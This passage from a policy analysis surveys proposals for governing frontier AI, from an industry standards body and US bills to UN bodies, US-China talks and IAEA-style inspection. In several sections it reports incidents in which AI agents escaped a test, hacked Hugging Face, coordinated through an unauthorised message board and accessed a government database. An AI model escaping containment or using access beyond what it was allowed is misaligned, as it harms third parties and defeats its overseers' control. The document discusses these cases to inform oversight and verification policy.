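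The arrangement could also shrink the pool of experts available to the EU AI Office, which has to weigh their recent contracts with developers.

### Three plans from three chief executives

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published plans for regulation by mid-July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds much agreement among the plans. All three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous.

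Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government supervises. Under his proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

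Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its plan first, on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. The plan, *a blueprint for a federal framework*, puts more weight on what the government already has, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in biological and nuclear defence that no company can replicate. OpenAI's Sam Altman nonetheless praised Hassabis's proposal, as did Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

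Rivals had a practical reason to agree that summer. In June, American export controls had forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily offline, and OpenAI had made major changes to its Sol model at the government's request, according to 杨, in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*. Both companies thought the measures excessive for the risks involved. The episode showed that the US government can already stop a frontier model, but it lacked a predictable procedure for doing so. A standards body would give developers one, along with a say in the rules.

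### How FINRA works

Hassabis took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private non-profit organisation that regulates American securities brokers. It has four features that an AI body would need to copy:

- **Compulsory membership.** Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join.
- **Examinations.** FINRA's staff inspect members' records and can demand documents and testimony.
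- **Penalties.** It can fine a firm or a person, suspend them, or expel them from the industry.
- **Government supervision.** The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm can then go to court.

The last feature is partly a constitutional matter. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited process before the SEC reviewed the decision. A private AI body that wanted to bar a developer from the market might well need similar government review, which would take time.

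Exclusion from the American market would be a stronger sanction than the EU can impose. Suppose that the developer with a turnover of €30 billion earns half of it in the United States, or €1.25 billion a month. At a 40% chance of detection, deterring a breach worth €2 billion would take a little over four months off the market. In the EU, where the same company earns €500 million a month, it would take more than ten. (Lost revenue again overstates lost profit, and the loss would be smaller if the body blocked only the newest model.)

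Skipping the review would also be easy to detect, because a company could hardly release a model in secret. But like the AI Act, the review could miss a model that a developer uses only internally, unless the body's powers also covered training and internal use.

For a while the administration seemed likely to adopt the FINRA model. In early July it was already negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). Bessent then helped develop a proposal for an industry-funded body answerable to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff reviewed the proposal. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By mid-September Trump was writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG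 AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later the companies signed the one-page commitment.

### Foreign members

An American standards body could bind foreign developers if its certification became a condition of deployment in the United States. Mistral or Alibaba would then need certification to sell there, just as American companies need to comply with the AI Act to sell in Europe. These foreign companies would be subject to the rules, but neither they nor their governments would have any part in writing them.

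Gadinis recounts a more cooperative example from accounting. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. Those bodies ran it for a quarter of a century, until the SEC refused to recognise its standards unless it reformed. In 2001 the committee became a board independent of the industry, with full-time members who gave up their positions at firms. In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments to the board but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use its standards.

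The board has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Its standards bind companies because national governments require compliance by law. An AI standards body's tests could spread in the same way, without a treaty. Experts would write one set of tests, and each government would make them compulsory for developers in its own market.

One weakness of the comparison is that the United States never adopted the international accounting standards and uses its own board's standards instead. Unlike accounting standards, rules for frontier AI could not work without the largest economy. The Council on Foreign Relations authors expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. China would be far more reluctant. Hassabis's body would work with US government agencies and national laboratories, and a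 Chinese developer is unlikely to hand over an unreleased model on those terms. Foreign governments would probably want seats on the board and their own evaluators before they accepted its certificates.

### Expertise and capture

The best argument for starting with the industry is that it has most of the people who know how to test frontier models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, this talent is the scarcest resource, inside and outside government. Gadinis adds that companies have been building the procedures for years. Microsoft, for instance, has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases involving sensitive uses since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He says the EU copied the companies' system "almost intact". That's an exaggeration, since the EU added the power to fine companies 3% of their turnover, but the duties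 to assess risks and test models do resemble what developers were already doing.

Gadinis also wants standards written outside government because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision of June 2026. He reads the decision as making every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answer to the president. A regulator could therefore favor companies the president likes and punish those he dislikes. This applies to the SEC too, so placing an AI body under its supervision would not fully protect that body from political pressure.

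The main argument against the proposed body is the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many of those ratings proved far too generous. FINRA tries to limit the problem by giving public governors a majority over industry representatives on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that this may not be enough, because public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest. It proposes that neutral funders pay for writing the standards and that the industry's money go to shared testing tools instead. This seems sensible, though the neutral funding would still have to be found every year.

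Capture in AI could also happen through the design of safety tests, a form less familiar from finance. There is no settled science for assessing frontier models, so whoever designs the tests has great freedom to decide what counts as safe. Even in good faith, the leading developers could choose tests that suit their own methods and burden smaller rivals.

A more basic problem is that a voluntary body places no duty on companies that stay out. Careful developers bear the delay and cost of testing while others release first. If a month's delay costs a member €500 million, it has more reason to leave with each rival that stays outside. This strengthens the case for the agency with legal powers that Amodei prefers and for Hassabis's second stage, when membership would become mandatory, but both require more than the companies' agreement.

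### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would supply the missing legal force. As of 4 December 2026, none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Distinctive feature |
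|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would change the position of embedded evaluators most. A developer could no longer send them away, and they would work for an authority with power to act on what they found. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would affect development as well as release. The Act's liability rule would cover cases like the Hugging Face hack, in which a model harms someone who never agreed to use it. The MONITOR Act is closest to Amodei's plan, but approval before release, like Hassabis's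 30-day review, would not cover a model that a developer keeps for internal use.

Any of these bills would also make an international agreement easier to carry out by giving the United States a regulator that could apply the agreed rules to its developers. But Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then developers would probably have replaced every frontier model now on the market.

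## The United Nations and the Council of Europe

An act of Congress would reach Chinese developers only when they did business in the United States. The United Nations has 193 member states, including the two main host states, the United States and China, so an agreement among its members could cover every developer. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI that countries outside Europe can join.

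### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

UN members agreed in 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular forum on AI governance. The General Assembly settled the terms of both in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly approved the first 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

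The Panel reviews research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its yearly report must be "non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments that a kind of model is dangerous but not that they should ban it. In June 2026 the Panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", by itself or through malicious users, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion, but the meeting does not adopt rules.

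Neither body can inspect a company or impose a penalty. The Panel cannot demand a developer's test results, so it has to rely on what companies and their victims disclose. This seriously limits its work because developers hold most of the evidence. But the Panel could help a later agreement by describing dangerous capabilities precisely enough for states to set thresholds. China is more likely to accept a definition from a UN panel than one from an American standards body.

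### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. It could join once the Convention is in force, but only if every party agreed to invite it.

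Signing a treaty does not oblige a state to carry it out. The Convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It was still not in force at the end of 2025. Until it is, signatories must only avoid defeating its purpose. American ratification is very unlikely under the Trump administration because the administration opposes global governance of AI.

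Even in force, the Convention would bind governments more firmly than companies. Article 3 requires each party to apply the treaty's principles to its public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, a party can choose between applying the same obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It declares its choice to the Council of Europe and can change it later. This was a compromise between the United States, which had wanted a treaty that left private companies out by default, and the EU, which had wanted one that covered them.

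Suppose two parties to the treaty each host a frontier developer. One requires risk assessments by law and fines companies that skip them. The other encourages its developer to sign pledges like the Seoul commitments. The second government would have to show that its measures are appropriate to the treaty's purpose, but "appropriate" is vague enough that it would probably succeed. Its developer could then ignore the pledges without breaking any law.

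The Convention also has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Convention might therefore apply if a model escapes from a test and breaks into other people's computers.

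Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each party must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The Conference can discuss the reports, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Whether a developer faces any penalty therefore depends on the law of its host state.

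### The July incident and the Security Council

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. They were running as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI's agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during similar tests.

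The UN's Scientific Panel published an account of the July incident as the General Assembly opened in September. The account described how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia has a clear interest in how OpenAI contains its agents but cannot send inspectors to San Francisco to check.

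On the same day, the Security Council held its first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, though it had debated AI before. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting and argued that the Council should address the subject because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, all addressed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises most of their requests, and Stanciuc adds Bengio's call for licensing:

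| | Standards | Incidents | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks | Fast, accurate reporting, and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | No company should build a system without strong evidence that it can keep it safe |
| Amodei | Global tests for misuse and loss of control | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify commitments |
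| Bengio | Agreements that promote AI that is safe by design | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Licences for frontier AI |

All three wanted better incident reporting. This is the easiest request to grant, and prompt reports would have helped European regulators in July. But a report usually comes after the damage, and the company with the most to hide writes it. As a partial solution, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share complete records of what their agents do, so that outsiders could check their accounts.

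The verification Amodei requested and the licences Bengio requested would constrain developers much more. A regulator could refuse a licence before a model is built or released. Bengio also rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." His criticism is too harsh on any single company, which may lose its place to a rival if it slows down alone. It is fairer to the companies as a group, though competition law could make an agreement among them risky without government help.

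Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. The American government was less keen on international decisions than American companies were. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, has supported talks within the UN on an international institution for AI since its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

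China's support has required little of it so far. While the United States blocks any such institution, nobody will ask China to let foreign inspectors into Alibaba or DeepSeek. The United States objects to global governance but not to every kind of cooperation, and it has reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

Unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, the Security Council can impose sanctions and order states to legislate. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to license its frontier developers, without waiting for national parliaments to ratify a treaty.

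Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Either of the main host states could therefore block it. It would also need better follow-up than Resolution 1540, whose committee reviews states' reports on themselves but does not carry out inspections.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days before the Council met, a group of leaders published a proposal for a new institution. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, organised the proposal. A few days earlier, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre had said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products.

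The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
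- **UN member states** should "explore creating" an international institution to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The Call asks companies to test their models but does not ask governments to make testing mandatory. This is an odd choice, because only governments can turn a company's promise to test into a requirement.

The proposed institution's threshold would be a capability, whereas the EU's AI Act starts from training compute. A capability is closer to what people fear, but a developer can measure it only once the model exists. If states agreed to meet once any model could run a cyberattack on a power grid without human help, the developer would probably be the first to know that a model had reached that point. The institution would find out only if the developer reported it or an outside evaluator discovered it. By the time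 ministers met, the company might have been using the model internally for weeks. Setting the threshold well below the dangerous level would give ministers more time.

The Call also does not specify what states could do at such a meeting. It calls for a body that can "enable" verification, which might mean sending inspectors or only publishing methods for national authorities to use. Stubb's description in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) suggests the weaker reading, since he speaks of institutions that would set standards and monitor how others verify them. The text does not mention penalties.

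Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names, including the president of the European Commission. The rest are leaders or ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because two of the names are from Finland.

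France was not a founding signatory. It is missing from the Finnish list, and Stanciuc named it among the absentees on 22 September, along with the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India. Other leaders could still endorse the Call, so later lists may be longer. France did show interest in the subject by calling the Security Council meeting that week and signing the Paris declaration in November.

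Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the Call as a first step. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (2026), he asked for binding oversight and for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future US-China deal. The hardware investment is probably his most practical request, because states can fund the research before they agree on any rules.

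### Plans for 2027

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year for managing AI risks (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). The next day, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and independent oversight. He also said companies should be held accountable, as they are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

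A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, though it might be enough for a political agreement on definitions and incident reports. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all of the persuading.

Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, may offer another route. Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement that year. The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, India, South Korea and the EU, which covers most of the states that matter for frontier AI. Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands is not a full member in its own right. The group works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding, so members would have to put any agreement into their own laws.

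On a smaller scale, Britain also agreed with Norway on 12 November to explore closer cooperation between their AI institutes on security and testing, and to look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025 that China planned to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. China presented it mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and to coordinate rules and standards, and did not propose inspections of developers. Such a body could attract many members by offering them technology, but the United States is unlikely to accept standards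 from an organisation based in Shanghai. If each host state set up its own organisation, other countries might have to choose between competing sets of rules.

### Universal membership and the power to act

One reason to include every state is fairness. An escaped agent can do harm in any country with an internet connection, and most governments have no say in how developers prevent that. Another is that if only a few states limited frontier development, a company could eventually move its training to a country outside the agreement. This risk is still fairly small, because the largest data centres are in the United States and replacing them would take years, but it will grow as other countries build their own.

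Most UN members have few AI developers to regulate. The countries that signed the Call, for instance, produced at most about ten of the 95 notable models released in 2025. An agreement among 190 countries would constrain very few frontier developers if it left out the two main host states.

The signatories of the Call have some leverage. The European Commission can already keep models off the EU market, and the Netherlands can restrict ASML's exports. But neither needs a new UN institution to use these powers.

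Large organisations are also slow. After the Security Council's AI debate in September 2025, the Stimson Center wrote that many UN procedures "were designed in an era of telegrams". A conference that meets once a year will often discuss models that developers have already replaced.

It therefore makes more sense to seek binding limits from the host states first and to use the UN for work that benefits from wide membership, such as defining incidents and capability thresholds. A treaty between the United States and China would still leave other countries free to host developers that wanted to avoid it. The Security Council could close that gap with a resolution like the one of 2004. By then, the two governments with the most reason to veto it would have accepted the same limits.

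## The United States and China: talks between the two host states

The United States and China could limit most frontier development without any other country's agreement, because they host most of the leading developers and most of the computing power. President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They have agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about incidents, but neither promise binds any company.

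### What a two-country agreement would cover

Each government would have to apply an agreement to its own developers through national law. China has more of the necessary law in place. Since August 2023 it has required companies to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if they offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. These rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. An American president can sign an executive agreement without the Senate's approval, but needs existing powers or an act of Congress to make companies comply. Export controls are one such power, and in June 2026 they were enough to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

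The agreement would not cover developers in other countries, such as Mistral AI in France and the South Korean companies. Most of them have far less computing power than the leaders, but that would protect the agreement only temporarily. If better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a developer with a ninth of the leaders' compute could match today's best models in two years. The United States and China would have to use that time to bring other countries into the agreement.

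It would also not affect models that anyone can already download. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta have published the weights of powerful models, and people can run copies or remove the models' safeguards without the developer's knowledge. The two governments could still stop their companies from publishing more dangerous ones.

### Washington, September 2026

The talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results.

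The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI in the seventh of its eight items. It announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes both in nearly the same words. But it calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and reports that both countries agreed to use that name, although the Chinese list calls it AI.

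More seriously, neither account defines an incident. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts would probably cover an AI agent that broke into a power company's network, but might not cover one that escaped from a test and did little damage, even though the escape could be the more useful warning.

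Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing is not on China's list. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

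### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump then told NBC both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition". The next day Bessent described a separate understanding about military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's account of the meeting.

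| | American officials | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Both leaders favour a minimum, so far undefined | No mention |
| Military use | No major military operation without a human involved | No mention of military AI; Xi said AI should always remain under human control |
| Further work | Safeguards on military use will hold despite competition over AI | More communication and coordination on AI's security risks |

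The United States and China seem to have no agreed text for the guardrails. If their leaders did not discuss what "minimum" means, officials had nothing to write down. In a speech the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

The military understanding is more specific and has a precedent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. Bessent's version covers many more weapons, but China has not confirmed it in the same way. It would also be hard to check, since a missile looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved the launch. The understanding concerns armed forces and would not change how OpenAI or Alibaba trains a model.

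Little had followed by early December, and neither government had publicly defined the guardrails or an incident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to divide their attention between AI, tariffs and a trade truce that expires in January. The summit is unlikely to produce AI rules, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan notes.

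### An incident channel and a verified commitment

An incident channel is most useful when an accident could look like an attack. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might suspect the US government. A quick message could explain what had happened and help the bank stop the intrusion. The two countries also plan a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees such mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

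But Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same one. Evidence such as complete records of the agents' actions would help, but neither account of the September deal includes a requirement for anyone to supply them.

Silence is even harder to interpret, because it might mean that there was no incident, that the government did not know of one, or that it chose not to disclose it. A verified commitment would give the other side more reason for confidence. Suppose both countries ban their developers from connecting untested models to the internet, and Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that a Chinese developer broke the ban this year. If China would admit half of such breaches, its silence lowers that estimate only to about 11%. If inspectors would find 90% of them, a clean inspection report lowers it to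 about 2%.

| | Incident channel | Verified commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side learns | What a government chooses to report | Whether developers are keeping a specific rule |
| When | After something has gone wrong | Before harm, if inspections are early enough |
| What companies must do | Nothing yet | Keep the rule, keep records and admit inspectors, once national law requires it |
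| Status in December 2026 | Agreed, with no public definition of an incident | Not agreed |

Even the channel will work badly unless companies report serious incidents to their governments quickly. No federal law in the United States makes frontier developers report every serious AI incident, and California's law gives them up to 15 days. A warning to Beijing could therefore arrive long after the agents had finished acting. The easiest improvement would be for each country to require its developers to report within hours.

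### From the hotline to inspectors

The new channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. The hotline was a teletype link and did not limit either country's weapons. The two countries took another 24 years to agree on a nuclear arms treaty with inspections on each other's soil.

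| Year signed | Agreement | What each side could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | Nothing |
| 1971 | Accidents agreement | Nothing, though each side promised immediate notice of certain nuclear accidents |
| 1972 | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Whatever its satellites and other remote sensors could detect |
| 1986 | Stockholm Document, with 33 other states | Military activities in the field, with each state obliged to accept up to three inspections a year |
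| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Missile sites, with up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five |
| 1991 | START I | Long-range nuclear forces, with up to 28 routine inspections a year |
| 2010 | New START (with Russia) | Long-range nuclear forces, with up to 18 inspections a year |

Inspections had been an obstacle from the beginning. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union, which feared espionage, offered no more than three. They failed to agree, so the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

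The treaties of 1972 avoided the problem by limiting things that satellites could count, such as missile silos. Mobile missiles were harder to count. By the time the two sides agreed to ban a class of them in 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev had dropped the Soviet objection to inspectors. Similarly, satellite images can show a large data centre but not which model is being trained inside it, so an agreement about models would need inspectors or technical methods of tracking chips and computations.

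The INF Treaty let Soviet inspectors keep a permanent watch at the gate of a plant in Magna, Utah, where the private company Hercules had made rocket motors for a banned missile, while Americans watched a factory at Votkinsk in Russia. This is an encouraging precedent for inspecting AI companies, but Hercules depended on government business. An AI developer with millions of private customers has more reason to resist, and the model weights it wants to protect are much easier to copy than a missile.

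Inspections can also stop. American and Russian inspectors carried out 328 under New START before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. The inspections never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

For AI, 24 years would be far too long. The United States and China could move faster by copying existing procedures, and could start with a few trial visits to data centres before agreeing on any limits. A political change like the one that made the Soviet Union accept inspectors would be harder to speed up.

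### Chips and rare earths as leverage

No higher authority can enforce a treaty between two rivals, so each side needs a way to penalise the other for a breach. The United States can limit China's supply of advanced chips. It has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and Nvidia's H200 is now the most advanced AI chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power, AsiaOne reports.

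The United States cannot control the supply alone, since it depends on manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. In November it signed a supply-chain pact with nine allies. Such cooperation makes a threat to cut off supplies more credible, because a buyer cannot simply buy from a company in an allied country instead.

China's main leverage is its control of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors and precision machinery. It introduced export controls on them in 2025 in response to American tariffs. The White House has since described China's promises on the subject in steadily weaker terms:

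- In November 2025, China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).
- In May 2026, it would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of metals such as yttrium and scandium, as fnnews (2026) reports.
- In September 2026, the two countries were still working towards "appropriate levels" of shipments, according to Fortune.

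The dispute remained unresolved after Shenzhen. The two governments have spent a year arguing over shipments of metal, even though these are fairly easy to count. A vague promise about the safety of AI models would be much harder to enforce.

Supporters of using chips as leverage can point out that the United States already has this sanction and can apply it quickly. It can stop issuing export licences without asking the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. The loss would affect Chinese developers in general, which would give Beijing a reason to police all of them. China could answer an American breach by holding back rare earths. The United States could also reward compliance with chips, for example by releasing a batch of licences after each successful inspection.

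However, a sanction deters only if the other side can avoid it by complying. Suppose American controls cost China €40 billion a year. If they stay in place whatever China does, a breach costs it nothing extra. If compliance would halve the loss, a detected breach costs China €20 billion a year, so with a 40% chance of detection the expected penalty is €8 billion a year. The September accounts do not link chip controls to AI safety, and Bessent calls America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China therefore has little reason to expect relief in return for safer AI.

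The controls also create obstacles to an agreement. An equal cap on future training could look to China like a way to preserve America's lead. Many of China's chips were smuggled in, so an honest declaration would expose years of illegal purchases. The two sides would probably need an amnesty for chips already in the country before China could let inspectors count them.

The leverage from chip export controls may also shrink. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If he is right, the United States could bargain with better chips for several more years. That would mean selling China computing power that could narrow the American lead, and Congress might try to block the sales. For now the controls probably make an agreement harder to reach, because Washington uses them to stay ahead and has not offered to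 relax them in exchange for inspections.

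## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspection of states

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to let inspectors into each other's data centres. Such inspections are routine in nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not use civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. Advocates of an international AI agency cite the IAEA as a model more often than any other body. Sam Altman and António Guterres had both proposed a similar agency for AI by mid-2023, as Afina and Lewis noted in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023).

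Most of the agency's inspection rights come from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States that join without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and each signs a safeguards agreement that lets the agency check its nuclear material. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

### How safeguards work

A safeguards agreement binds the state. National law then requires the companies that run reactors and fuel plants to measure their nuclear material, keep records and admit inspectors. The agency therefore never has to take a company to court, but it needs a government willing to make its companies cooperate.

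The state begins by declaring all its nuclear material and the design of its nuclear facilities. For each facility, inspectors then calculate whether anything is missing:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 450 kg. It should have 350 kg left. If inspectors measure only 340 kg, they have to explain a gap of 10 kg.

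To judge whether a gap matters, inspectors compare it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists this quantity for each material and gives estimates of how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts. "Highly enriched" uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

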